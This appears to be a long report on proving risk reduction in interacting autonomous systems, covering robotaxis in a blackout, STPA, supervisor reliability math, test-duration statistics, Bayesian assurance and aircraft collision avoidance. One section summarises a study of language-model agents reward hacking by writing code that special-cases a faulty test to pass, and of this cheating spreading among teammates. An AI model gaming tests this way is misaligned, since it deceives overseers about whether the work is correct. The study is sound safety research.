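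Waymo and the city disagree on the size of the problem. At a hearing in January, Waymo's representative spoke of a "small number of instances" of obstruction and declined to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company disclosed that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and some cars must have stopped more than once.

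Waymo points out that not every stop was related to a dark traffic signal. It knew of two cases in which emergency crews moved a car, and the city found at least four. SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, against six on the Saturday before, and considers 42 too low because staff put their duties before record-keeping. SFMTA also admits that it can hardly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, which raised the fire department's calls from a daily average of 507 to 801. There is good evidence that the cars obstructed crews and fairly good evidence of how, but not enough to tell how much they slowed the city's emergency response overall.

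Stopping to request confirmation at a confusing junction is sensible for a single car because it protects the passenger, but the stationary car obstructs the city's traffic. Stopping lowers the risk of a collision and raises the risk that an ambulance comes late, and a safety case about collisions covers only the first risk. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its service was young, and was still adapting it to the larger fleet. The precaution depended on somebody answering promptly. That was a reasonable assumption while cars ran into difficulty one at a time, but the power cut was a common cause that led hundreds of cars to request confirmation. It also increased the need for fire crews and cut the power at some of Waymo's own premises. A test with one car at one dark signal would not have revealed these problems. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon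 University who has long studied the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that he saw a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software.

Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety issue that new rules should address. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, has since taken a harder line on driverless vehicles in general. In July 2026, its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* described a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders, including vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes. In the accompanying letter to developers, NHTSA rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases". Although a power cut of this size is unusual, fire engines are common on city streets.

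### When agents behave differently in company

Each robotaxi in San Francisco probably did what it would have done alone, and the harm came from how many there were. Other AI systems change their behaviour in response to their neighbours. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) demonstrated this in 17 experiments with agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Vaid wrote down the design and analysis of each experiment before running it, which makes it harder to pick flattering results afterwards.

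The agents had to solve programming problems, and sets of automatic tests checked their code. One test in each set expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

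When the agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of what teammates had submitted. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Someone relying on the solo rate would expect about one agent in a team of 16 to cheat, but about 15 would if all 16 had seen an accepted cheat.

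Part of the increase came from the teams' instructions rather than from the presence of other agents. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told the teams that their work would count as accepted once it passed the tests they could see. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they received this sentence, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 without it. A solo test that included the sentence would have come much closer to the teams' first-round behaviour.

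Cheating spread even when the cheats were rejected. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Three rounds after cheating first became visible, 30% of the agents were cheating if the honest agents kept quiet, compared with 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%.

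The effect did not appear in every model or on every problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. So solo tests predict the behaviour of some agents on some tasks, but nobody can tell from those tests alone which agents and tasks they are.

None of these percentages applies to vehicles or power grids. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat himself. A brake controller does not read other vehicles' code to see whether it was marked as approved. The finding is more relevant to machines that plan with a language model and share a record. For example, a delivery robot might read that another robot crossed a closed bridge and that the system marked the parcel "delivered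 on time". Vaid's results are a good reason to test, with several robots, whether it would then cross the bridge too. An assurance case that applies an error rate from isolated tests to a group needs a separate argument that the rate stays the same when other systems are present.

### Looking for hazards in the control structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards like those that struck the ferries. Its users assume that a system stays safe only if someone or something keeps it within safe limits, and that accidents happen when this control is inadequate, whether or not a part has broken. The DynaSoS team regards STPA as the state of the art for collaborating vehicles, robots and drones. Thomas (2020) sets out its four steps in his teaching slides. The San Francisco case shows how they work, though with the advantage of hindsight.

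Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is that somebody dies or suffers worse injuries because help comes late, and the hazard is a robotaxi blocking an emergency vehicle. Analysts also set the system's boundary at this stage. If it includes only the car, they miss the hazard, so it must also include the remote assistants, the hotline and the city's dispatchers.

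Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. The car's software controls the brakes. A remote assistant receives the car's requests and controls it by confirming that it may go. Fleet managers can suspend the service. The city's dispatchers can only ask companies to act, by using the hotline or sending messages to avoid an area. The mayor's texts don't appear in the diagram because nobody had planned them. His need to send them suggests that the planned route was too weak.

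In the third step, analysts take each order in the diagram and ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop too soon or carry on too long. A few results for this case:

| Controller | Action | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Car's software | Stop and wait for confirmation | The car waits too long in the path of an ambulance |
| Remote assistant | Confirm that the car may go | The answer comes late, or comes just as a fire engine is crossing |
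| Fleet manager | Suspend the service | The order comes after many cars are already stuck |
| Dispatcher | Ask the company to move a car | The request does not get past the hotline queue |

The last step is to work out how each of these could come about. Often the controller's model of the situation is wrong. Thomas (2024) gives the example of the lost spacecraft Mars Polar Lander. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, the sensors reported a touchdown, and the computer switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors responded to a real vibration, and the software followed its instructions. In San Francisco, a fleet manager could have acted late because no alarm reported the surge in requests, and a car could have asked for help because it had no information that the whole district had lost power. Waymo has since introduced an alert for such surges and a way to mark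 a region as blacked out.

The analysis also helps in judging California's new remedy, which lets first responders draw a digital boundary around an emergency and requires the company to get its cars out within two minutes, according to FOX LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*. Dispatchers can now give an order instead of a request. But they had sent messages to avoid the Grant Avenue area at 5:32 and 5:37 pm, and the fire crew still met a blocked street. A car that won't move until a remote assistant answers can't leave when ordered either, so the order works only if the company also shortens the queue. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that the state will fine companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, which is a long time compared with the four minutes the first crew took to reach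 the fire near Grant Avenue.

An analysis of component failures would have covered what happens if the camera, the radio link or the brakes break. It would probably have missed the remote assistant who gives the right answer ten minutes late. A careful analyst might have included a late answer, but only as a fault that affects one car at a time. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. They teach and promote the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Even if STPA finds more scenarios, it may not find them all. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) lists a way to check scenarios for completeness among the goals of a newer procedure.

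Independent ownership also makes the analysis harder, because analysts can only draw the control structure if its owners describe their parts. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car. Without that number, the city's analysts can list late answers from remote operators as a possibility, but they cannot tell how large an outage would cause them.

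Even a complete analysis would not give a probability. Leveson and Thomas explain that failure probabilities make sense for events that occur at random with a stable pattern, such as the corrosion of metal parts, but not for the behavior of software or people. Software that waits for confirmation will wait every time the same conditions arise. How often a blackout, heavy evening traffic, a large fleet and an ambulance call coincide does vary, and there is no long record of this for a growing fleet with changing software.

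Their position is a little too strict, since engineers can estimate some of these frequencies, for example from a utility's record of power cuts, and can measure error rates for learned components. But those numbers have to come from outside STPA. The method helps engineers see which possible accidents to include when they add up risk, but it doesn't provide the probabilities. Waymo's engineers can use STPA to explain which scenario their new alert addresses, but not to calculate how many late ambulances the alert will prevent.

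## Why is it harder to show a reduction in risk than to build the mechanism for it?

Waymo's engineers can test their new alert in an afternoon by faking a surge of requests and checking that it goes off. To show that the alert prevents late ambulances, they would have to know how many ambulances the cars would delay without it. They can't learn that from an afternoon's test, and even several years of operation may not be enough, because the city, the fleet and the software will all have changed.

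Schneider and colleagues argue that the ability to build highly automated, cooperating systems has "basically outgrown" the ability to assure them. They therefore consider assurance the most urgent of three kinds of obstacles, the others being technology and outside conditions such as laws and standards. They find the technology fairly straightforward and see nothing in the outside conditions that must block progress. Adler and colleagues add that connecting systems and giving them AI makes them more complex, which conflicts with the old safety rule of keeping things simple. A safety mechanism adds to this complexity because it is more software that can fail or act at the wrong moment.

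Engineers can build a mechanism by making it work in the cases they have thought of, but to show that it reduces risk, they have to compare the risk with and without it across all the cases that matter, including those nobody thought of. One demonstration is enough to establish that a supervisor can brake for a pedestrian, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the supervisor will miss one, or how often it will brake for a plastic bag with a lorry close behind.

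### A supervisor that catches 99% of failures

Suppose a fleet of driverless buses has a baseline rate, r₀, of one hazardous event per 100,000 hours of driving (the figures here are invented). The company adds a supervisor, a separate program that brakes when the main software is about to do something dangerous. In tests, the supervisor catches a share *c* = 99% of dangerous failures, so the company expects the risk to fall a hundredfold.

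It will fall by less, for two reasons. In a share *b* = 5% of dangerous failures, the cause that misleads the main software also disables the supervisor. The supervisor also brakes when it shouldn't, and these false stops cause *s* = 2 hazardous events of their own per 10 million hours. The new rate is

r₁ = r₀[b + (1 − b)(1 − c)] + s

| Source of the remaining risk | Events per 10 million hours |
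|---|---|
| One cause disables both programs | 5.00 |
| The supervisor works but misses the failure | 0.95 |
| A false stop causes the event | 2.00 |
| Total | 7.95 |

The baseline is 100 events per 10 million hours, so the supervisor reduces the risk 12.6-fold. That is well worth having, but far short of a hundredfold. A better supervisor would hardly help, because even if it caught every failure that did not disable it, seven events would remain and the reduction would be about 14-fold. Halving *b* would help more, raising the reduction to about 18-fold.

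Of these numbers, *c* is the easiest to measure, because engineers can provoke failures and count how many the supervisor catches. But *b* and *s* account for almost nine tenths of the remaining risk. The formula also counts all events as equally bad. If a false stop usually leads to a dented bumper and should therefore count only a tenth as much, the reduction is about 16-fold.

### Who knows the four numbers?

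Once every bus has a supervisor, nobody can observe how the buses would perform without one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that a safe outcome after the supervisor brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to use data from just before the intervention to simulate what would have happened without it, including how other road users would have reacted. The result therefore depends on the model used in the simulation.

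If one of those road users is a rival's robotaxi, a good model would need the rival's software, which the rival has no reason to share. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) report in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a guide for American military testers, that proprietary restrictions have already made several otherwise transparent systems black boxes to their testers. A bus company is unlikely to get more access from a competitor than a defence ministry gets from its own suppliers.

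Estimating the catch rate *c* requires records that separate missed dangers from needless interventions. Salako and Muhammad give a made-up log of 50,000 decisions with two of each. A coarser log might report only the total of four errors. If 200 of the decisions called for braking, two misses mean that the supervisor caught 99% of the dangers, but if all four errors were misses, it caught 98%. Salako and Muhammad show that coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor makes cautious assumptions about the missing detail.

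The harm from false stops, *s*, often falls on somebody else, such as the driver behind or a patient waiting for an ambulance. During the San Francisco power cut, the company had the record of its cars' stops and the fire department had the record of its obstructed crews, so neither could have worked out *s* from its own files.

### Failures with a common cause

The remaining number, *b*, is the hardest. The bus company may have given the supervisor its own camera and computer, yet both programs may use a map from the same supplier. The robotaxi that is supposed to warn the bus about hidden pedestrians may use that map too, without either owner knowing what the other has bought. Adler and colleagues also describe software that moves between shared computers while it runs. This saves resources but makes common causes of failure harder to analyze, because the main software and its supervisor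 could run on separate machines one day and on the same one the next. According to the roadmap, engineers so far limit this practice to non-critical applications.

Butler and Finelli's NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, shows why testing whether two programs fail independently doesn't work for very reliable systems. They consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that run once a second and take a majority vote. Each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that two coincide within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they aren't, the same three failure rates allow that chance to be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

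A long test doesn't settle whether the versions fail independently. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. Engineers could run the system for a hundred years and would most likely see no joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would underestimate the failure rate more than 300-fold.

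When joint failures are frequent enough to observe, the failures tend not to be independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on average 0.07% of the time, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Programs can fail together even if they share no parts. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are hard for all programs. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. For example, again with invented figures, suppose two pedestrian detectors from different makers each miss half of the pedestrians in thick fog, which occurs in 1% of situations, and one in a thousand in all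 other situations. Overall, each detector misses 0.6%. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian in about 0.004% of cases. Instead, both miss in 0.25% of cases, 70 times as often, because fog affects both detectors.

The second detector is still useful because it more than halves the misses. Littlewood and Strigini report that a second version also helped in experiments, but by much less than it would have if the versions failed independently.

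### How long does a failure-free test have to last?

Instead of estimating *b*, *c* and *s* one by one, the bus company could run the complete buses and count hazardous events. If events occur at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). This probability falls to 5% when λT = ln 20, which is about 3. So the failure-free time needed to support a limit λ with 95% confidence is

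T ≈ 3/λ.

Testing against a limit of one event per million hours takes 3 million hours of operation. A thousand buses that each run ten hours a day would need 300 days to accumulate those hours.

A good bus will probably fail the test. The buses in the example have 0.795 events per million hours, which is within the limit, but they have only a 9% chance of completing 3 million hours without an event. The company would have to test for longer and allow for a few events, or build buses much safer than it claims they are.

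Even a pass would only put an upper limit on r₁. To show a reduction, the company also needs to estimate r₀, which requires hours of operation without the supervisor. If it records ten events in a million such hours, the 95% interval for r₀ runs from about 5 to 18 events per million hours, and the claimed reduction is uncertain by the same proportion.

Deaths are rarer than hazardous events, so it takes more driving to show that their rate is low. Kalra and Paddock did the best-known calculation for the RAND Corporation, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses it as a point of comparison. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same 3/λ rule, an autonomous car has to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Two thousand robotaxis driving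 150 miles a day would need two and a half years to cover that distance, with the same software throughout.

Small improvements take far longer to confirm. If the cars' true death rate is 20% below that of human drivers, RAND estimates that it would take about 5 billion miles of driving to show that they are better, with about 43 deaths over that distance. Preventing one in five deaths would be a great success in public health, but for most of those miles the cars' record would be hard to distinguish from luck.

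Aviation requirements are even stricter. Butler and Finelli consider a computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so waiting for the first failure would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

Fixing faults as testing reveals them improves reliability more and more slowly. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of tests on a command and control system, the total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that appear most frequently get fixed first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and each matters less. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can rule that out.

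Littlewood and Strigini also give a rule for an observer who starts with no knowledge of the system. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 3 million hours without failure, the probability of surviving another 3 million is therefore only 50%.

### What earlier evidence can save

Before a company puts a driverless bus on the road, it has evidence from design reviews, simulations and earlier products, and it wants this evidence to count. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor uses such evidence before the test to assign a probability to every possible failure rate (the prior), and then updates these probabilities with the test results.

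When a test produces few or no failures, however, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90% sure that this car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers". It then finds the least favourable result across all priors consistent with that statement.

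After a clean record, the least favourable prior is easy to picture. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the car meets its design target ε, and let *p* be the limit that the company wants to demonstrate. The worst case puts the probability θ exactly at ε and all the rest at *p*, so the car is either very good or just barely unacceptable. The second possibility is the hardest one for a clean record to rule out. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the car is better than *p* is

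θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Setting this to 95% and solving for the distance gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set *p* to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of it. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car's death rate is no higher than ε (θ = 90%), the car needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the assessor starts out only 10% confident, the car needs 476 million. Less demanding claims need distances that are practical to drive. A farm robot that is allowed one failure in a thousand miles needs fewer than a thousand miles without a failure if the assessor is already 90% confident that it fails no more than once in ten thousand.

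The saving depends on justifying the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving that figure from the record of similar systems that went through similar checks. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, the probability that it succeeds in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes out of eight. The eight products must also resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software. A bus company might have a record of eight comparable supervisors, but it can't have one that covers eight comparable cities where other people's robots operate.

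A single fatal accident can also cancel the reduction in miles that prior confidence allows. Zhao and colleagues calculate the distance needed, after one death, to support a death rate a little under two fifths of the human rate. A standard Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand gives 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method with 90% prior confidence gives 3.9 billion. The conservative figure is higher because the method's worst case is now that the assessor had believed the car was practically perfect, and a death is very hard to reconcile with that belief. Even without a death, no amount of driving can support a claim that the car is safer than its design target, because the assessor's statement gives no grounds for one.

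Moving to another city can also require many more test miles. Suppose the company takes the car to a second city after it has completed its 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the first city required, because the strong belief about the design target applied only to the first city.

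*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a change of season. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter for the same car in the same city. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, even though only the season has changed, and collecting more winter scenarios adds less and less. In a system of systems, by contrast, one of the other owners may change something every week.

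### When the comparison itself changes

Companies often aim for what the industry calls a positive risk balance, meaning that the autonomous car does less harm than a comparable car with a human driver. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as comparable. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against using a national death rate as the baseline, since the target should fit the conditions in which the car will drive and take account of who bears the risk. Measured against a national rate, a taxi that never leaves the city centre would look safer partly because it avoids fast country roads.

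Sometimes the right baseline is public transport rather than a human-driven car. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that robotaxis may draw passengers from public transport, which is far safer than driving. If a robotaxi has half the risk per mile of a human-driven car, and a bus has a tenth of the car's risk, the robotaxi service increases total harm when more than about 56% of its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus rather than driven.

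The baseline also changes over time. If private cars in the city get better automatic brakes during the year in which the bus company introduces its supervisor, the number of hazardous events will fall for both reasons. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly count the whole fall as the supervisor's effect.

Rare hazards are a separate problem. Koopman and Widen warn that the risk may be heavy-tailed, meaning much of it comes from many hazards that are each very rare. If a thousand kinds of hazard each turn up once in 100 million hours, together they cause one event per 100,000 hours, which equals the bus fleet's entire baseline rate. A test of 3 million hours would reveal about 30 of them, and repairing all 30 perfectly would still leave 97% of the risk. Littlewood and Strigini cite similar evidence from large software systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused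 an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Simulation can supply the missing hours cheaply, but the simulated street contains only what somebody put into it. Porter and colleagues concede that some systems are both too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. If the same team writes the simulator and the supervisor, a gap in the team's knowledge will affect both, causing a common-cause failure between the product and its evidence. The supervisor will then perform well in simulation without ever being tested on the hazard it can't handle.

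People also change their behaviour in response to automation. Koopman and Widen describe a recall that followed collisions between partly automated cars and emergency vehicles, with at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. Part of the problem was that the cars did too little to keep their drivers attentive. An estimate of the technology's benefit that assumed drivers would stay as watchful as before would have been too high. Pedestrians may likewise learn that driverless buses always stop, and step out more readily. Whether this happens, and how much, has to be observed in real traffic, because a test track has no ordinary pedestrians whose habits could change.

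Finally, the owner may use the safety margin to improve performance. Schneider and colleagues state that better performance is the main goal of their approach, dynamic risk management, though they want the system to remain safe. A system that knows its current situation no longer has to assume the worst. The bus that needed a gap of 35 metres for a wet road and slow software could close up to 17 metres when the road is dry and the software is quick. This is sensible, but it changes the reduction in risk. If driving closer would triple the risk of a bus without a supervisor, then the supervised bus has about 20 events per 10 million hours instead of 7.95. That is a 15-fold reduction compared with an unsupervised bus at the short gap, but a fivefold reduction compared with the buses that passengers used to ride. Both figures are correct, but a company will be tempted to publish the larger one.

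### Is this only the old problem of software?

AI and independent ownership do not cause the statistical part of the difficulty. Butler and Finelli wrote about flight computers, and Littlewood and Strigini expressly described a problem of all complex systems. The rule of 3/λ applies to a door interlock as much as to a neural network.

The classic results can even support the case for autonomous vehicles. In Butler and Finelli's analysis, failure rates become impossible to demonstrate when they are below one in 10 million hours. Human drivers' death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is about one in 3 million hours at an average of 30 miles an hour, which is above that limit. A large fleet can therefore show that it is about as safe as human drivers. To show that it is a hundred times safer, the design target in Zhao and colleagues' example, it would have to demonstrate a rate far below the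 limit.

Makers of conventional products have never relied on operating hours alone as evidence. They also keep designs simple, change little from one generation to the next, build in a margin against overload, and check the design against a specification. Littlewood and Strigini found these methods weaker for software than for mechanical parts, partly because engineers can't add margin to software the way they can make a steel beam twice as thick. The methods are weaker still for learned components, which have no complete specification, and for systems of systems, whose independent owners can make large changes to their own systems without asking anyone. The case for a reduction in risk then has to rely more on operating experience, but frequent changes make that experience go out of date faster.

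A simple supervisor makes a reduction in risk somewhat easier to show. Zhao and colleagues note that a program whose only task is to bring the car to a safe stop may not need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional means. Such verification supports a high value of *c*, but it doesn't show whether the supervisor receives correct information or what happens to the traffic behind when the car stops.

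### Is a lower average enough?

Koopman and Widen object to using a reduction in total risk as the goal. In their hypothetical example, automation halves the number of road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 100 people a year died before automation, including 20 pedestrians, total deaths would fall to 50 but pedestrian deaths would rise to 40, so most of those killed would be outside the vehicles.

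One proposal is to define safety as meeting a set of constraints. A limit on total risk would typically be one of them. Others could forbid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, or programming a car to roll through stop signs, even if a study found that rolling through them prevented rear-end collisions.

Someone who cares about the total can answer that keeping the old traffic would mean 50 more deaths a year, and that the people killed would have a complaint too. The disagreement is about whether a company may impose extra danger on people who get nothing in return, provided that others gain more. Koopman and Widen argue that some of the people affected will not accept this. That is surely true, but it doesn't prove that those people are right. Koopman and Widen's definition is practical because it doesn't require everybody to agree. People who care only about the total can set that one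 constraint, and others can add theirs.

The additional constraints, however, mostly make assurance more work. If a fifth of road deaths are pedestrians, showing that a car kills no more pedestrians than human drivers do takes five times the distance needed for road deaths overall, or nearly 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death. Rules of behaviour are easier to check. Koopman and Widen suggest one that tells a car to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is near. Engineers can test this directly, without a baseline. Koopman and Widen also consider such rules more practical than asking a car maker to analyse every hazard in the surrounding system of systems. But such a rule is only a proxy for what people care about, and a fleet can obey it perfectly while ambulances still arrive late for a reason the rule doesn't cover.

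### The cost of waiting

If the supervisor works, every month the company spends proving it before using it means more preventable hazardous events. The fleet of 1,000 buses drives 3.65 million hours a year. In that time it would have about 36 hazardous events without the supervisor and three with it, so a year's delay means 33 or 34 preventable events. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of American workshops, describes the general dilemma that demanding too much assurance can stifle innovation, while demanding too little puts the public in danger now.

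The objection is strong when a bus already in service is only getting an extra brake. It is weaker for a new driverless service, because it assumes the benefit that the company has yet to show. If the service is more dangerous than what it replaces, the delay will have saved lives.

Developers can release a system in stages and gather evidence at each one, rather than either waiting or releasing it fully. Porter and colleagues recommend treating a difficult system like a trainee doctor. Testers first approve its least risky skill for use under supervision. Meanwhile, the system records what it would have done with the riskier ones, and testers give it more freedom as that record improves. Salako and Muhammad mention a statistical version called confidence bootstrapping. The operator starts with limited exposure, and each period of safe driving supports a cautious prediction for the next period,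 when exposure is somewhat greater.

An even simpler option for the bus company is to fit supervisors to 500 buses this year, chosen by lot, since it probably cannot fit all 1,000 at once. If the example's figures are right, the buses without supervisors will have about 18 hazardous events and the others one or two. A result of 18 to 1 would show with 95% confidence that the supervisor reduces the risk at least 2.8-fold. The company still wouldn't know whether the true reduction was threefold or twelvefold, but it would have very good evidence within a year, and at little extra cost, that the supervisor helps.

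This works best when the two groups of buses don't affect each other, but in a system of systems they do. When a supervised bus stops for no reason, the unsupervised bus behind it may crash. The crash then counts against the wrong group and makes the supervisor look better than it is. An ambulance delayed by the stop appears in neither group's record. The company could avoid much of this by fitting the supervisor to all the buses in some districts and none in the others, and by asking the city for its ambulance times. But a city with ten districts gives it only ten units to compare, instead of a thousand.

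## Where has a risk reduction been measured, and how?

For more than thirty years, airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is similar to the bus supervisor. It tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if one comes dangerously close. Engineers measure how much it helps by simulating the same flights with and without it. Waymo instead compares the crashes of its driverless taxis on real roads with those of human drivers in the same areas. Both comparisons show a large reduction in risk, but they depend on conditions that most systems of systems don't meet.

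### Collision avoidance in the air

TCAS sends out radio signals, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance and altitude, and how soon a collision could happen. If the danger is close, it gives the pilots an order called a resolution advisory. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one aircraft is told to climb and the other to descend, even if they belong to rival airlines. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, an article from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the US Congress made TCAS compulsory after a collision over Cerritos, California, and all large passenger and cargo aircraft must now carry it. TCAS is a simpler case than a driverless bus because it involves no machine learning and a pilot carries out its orders.

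Engineers measure its benefit with the risk ratio, which is the number of near-collisions with the system divided by the number without it. A near-collision usually means that two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If *N* near-collisions happen without the system, *U* of them still happen with it, and the system causes *I* new ones, then

risk ratio = (U + I) / N.

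The first part, U/N, is the unresolved risk, and the second, I/N, is the induced risk. In an invented example, 1,000 encounters would end in a near-collision without TCAS. With TCAS, 80 of them still do, and 20 other encounters that would have ended harmlessly become near-collisions because an aircraft climbs or descends into the other's path. The risk ratio is 10%. International experts set separate limits for the two parts when they drew up safety objectives for the system. This makes sense because the passengers in those 20 encounters would have been better off without TCAS.

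To count *U* and *I*, engineers have to know how each encounter would end with TCAS and without it. The bus company can't observe both outcomes for its supervisor, and an airline can't observe both for TCAS, because each encounter happens only once. In a simulation, engineers can run the same encounter twice, once with TCAS and once without it.

### Encounter models

To make the simulated encounters realistic, engineers pick out occasions in radar recordings when two aircraft came close, and fit a statistical model to them. The model describes how often each combination of height, speed, climb rate, turn and angle of approach occurs. A computer then draws many new encounters from the model and simulates each with and without the collision avoidance system. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) provided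 such a model for American aircraft that carry transponders. "Correlated" means that the two aircraft's movements depend on each other, for example because a controller is directing them.

The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* describes a version of ACAS Xa adapted using over 12 million flight hours of European radar data. The simulated encounters were equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take more than 8,000 years to fly that many hours. The simulation can cover them because it skips the hours in which no aircraft come near each other.

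But 30 billion simulated hours are less informative than 30 billion real hours, because the model is based on only 12 million hours of radar recordings. A kind of encounter that never occurs in those recordings could still occur as often as once in 4 million hours, by the 3/λ rule for tests without a failure. Thirty billion real hours could then include 7,500 such encounters. The model may produce some of them by combining features of recorded encounters, but it can't be relied on to produce them all.

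The simulation also needs a model of the pilots. The Lincoln Laboratory article notes that, according to radar records, pilots don't always respond as the TCAS logic assumes. This matters a great deal for the result. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets ceilings on the risk ratio of the logic in standard simulations, for an aircraft whose own pilots follow its advisories:

| The other aircraft | Highest permitted risk ratio |
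|---|---|
| Has no such system | 0.18 |
| Has one, but its pilots do not respond | 0.32 |
| Has one, and its pilots respond | 0.04 |

These ceilings are design requirements, and the risk in real airspace also depends on broken transponders and how crews behave. The middle row has the highest ceiling because the two systems divide the manoeuvres between the aircraft, but one aircraft then does not carry out its part. If other crews fail to respond in one encounter in ten, a system exactly at the ceilings would have an average ratio of 0.068 instead of 0.04.

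That average assumes that crews ignore advisories equally often in all encounters. In *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss criticize the usual pilot models for this kind of assumption and warn that simulations based on them may underestimate the risk of collision. If crews ignore 30% of the advisories in encounters that would otherwise end in a near-collision, perhaps because the situation is confusing, the ratio rises to 0.124, even though they may still ignore only 10% of advisories across all encounters.

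### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was working alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, who didn't know about the advisories and repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended, and all 71 people died in the collision.

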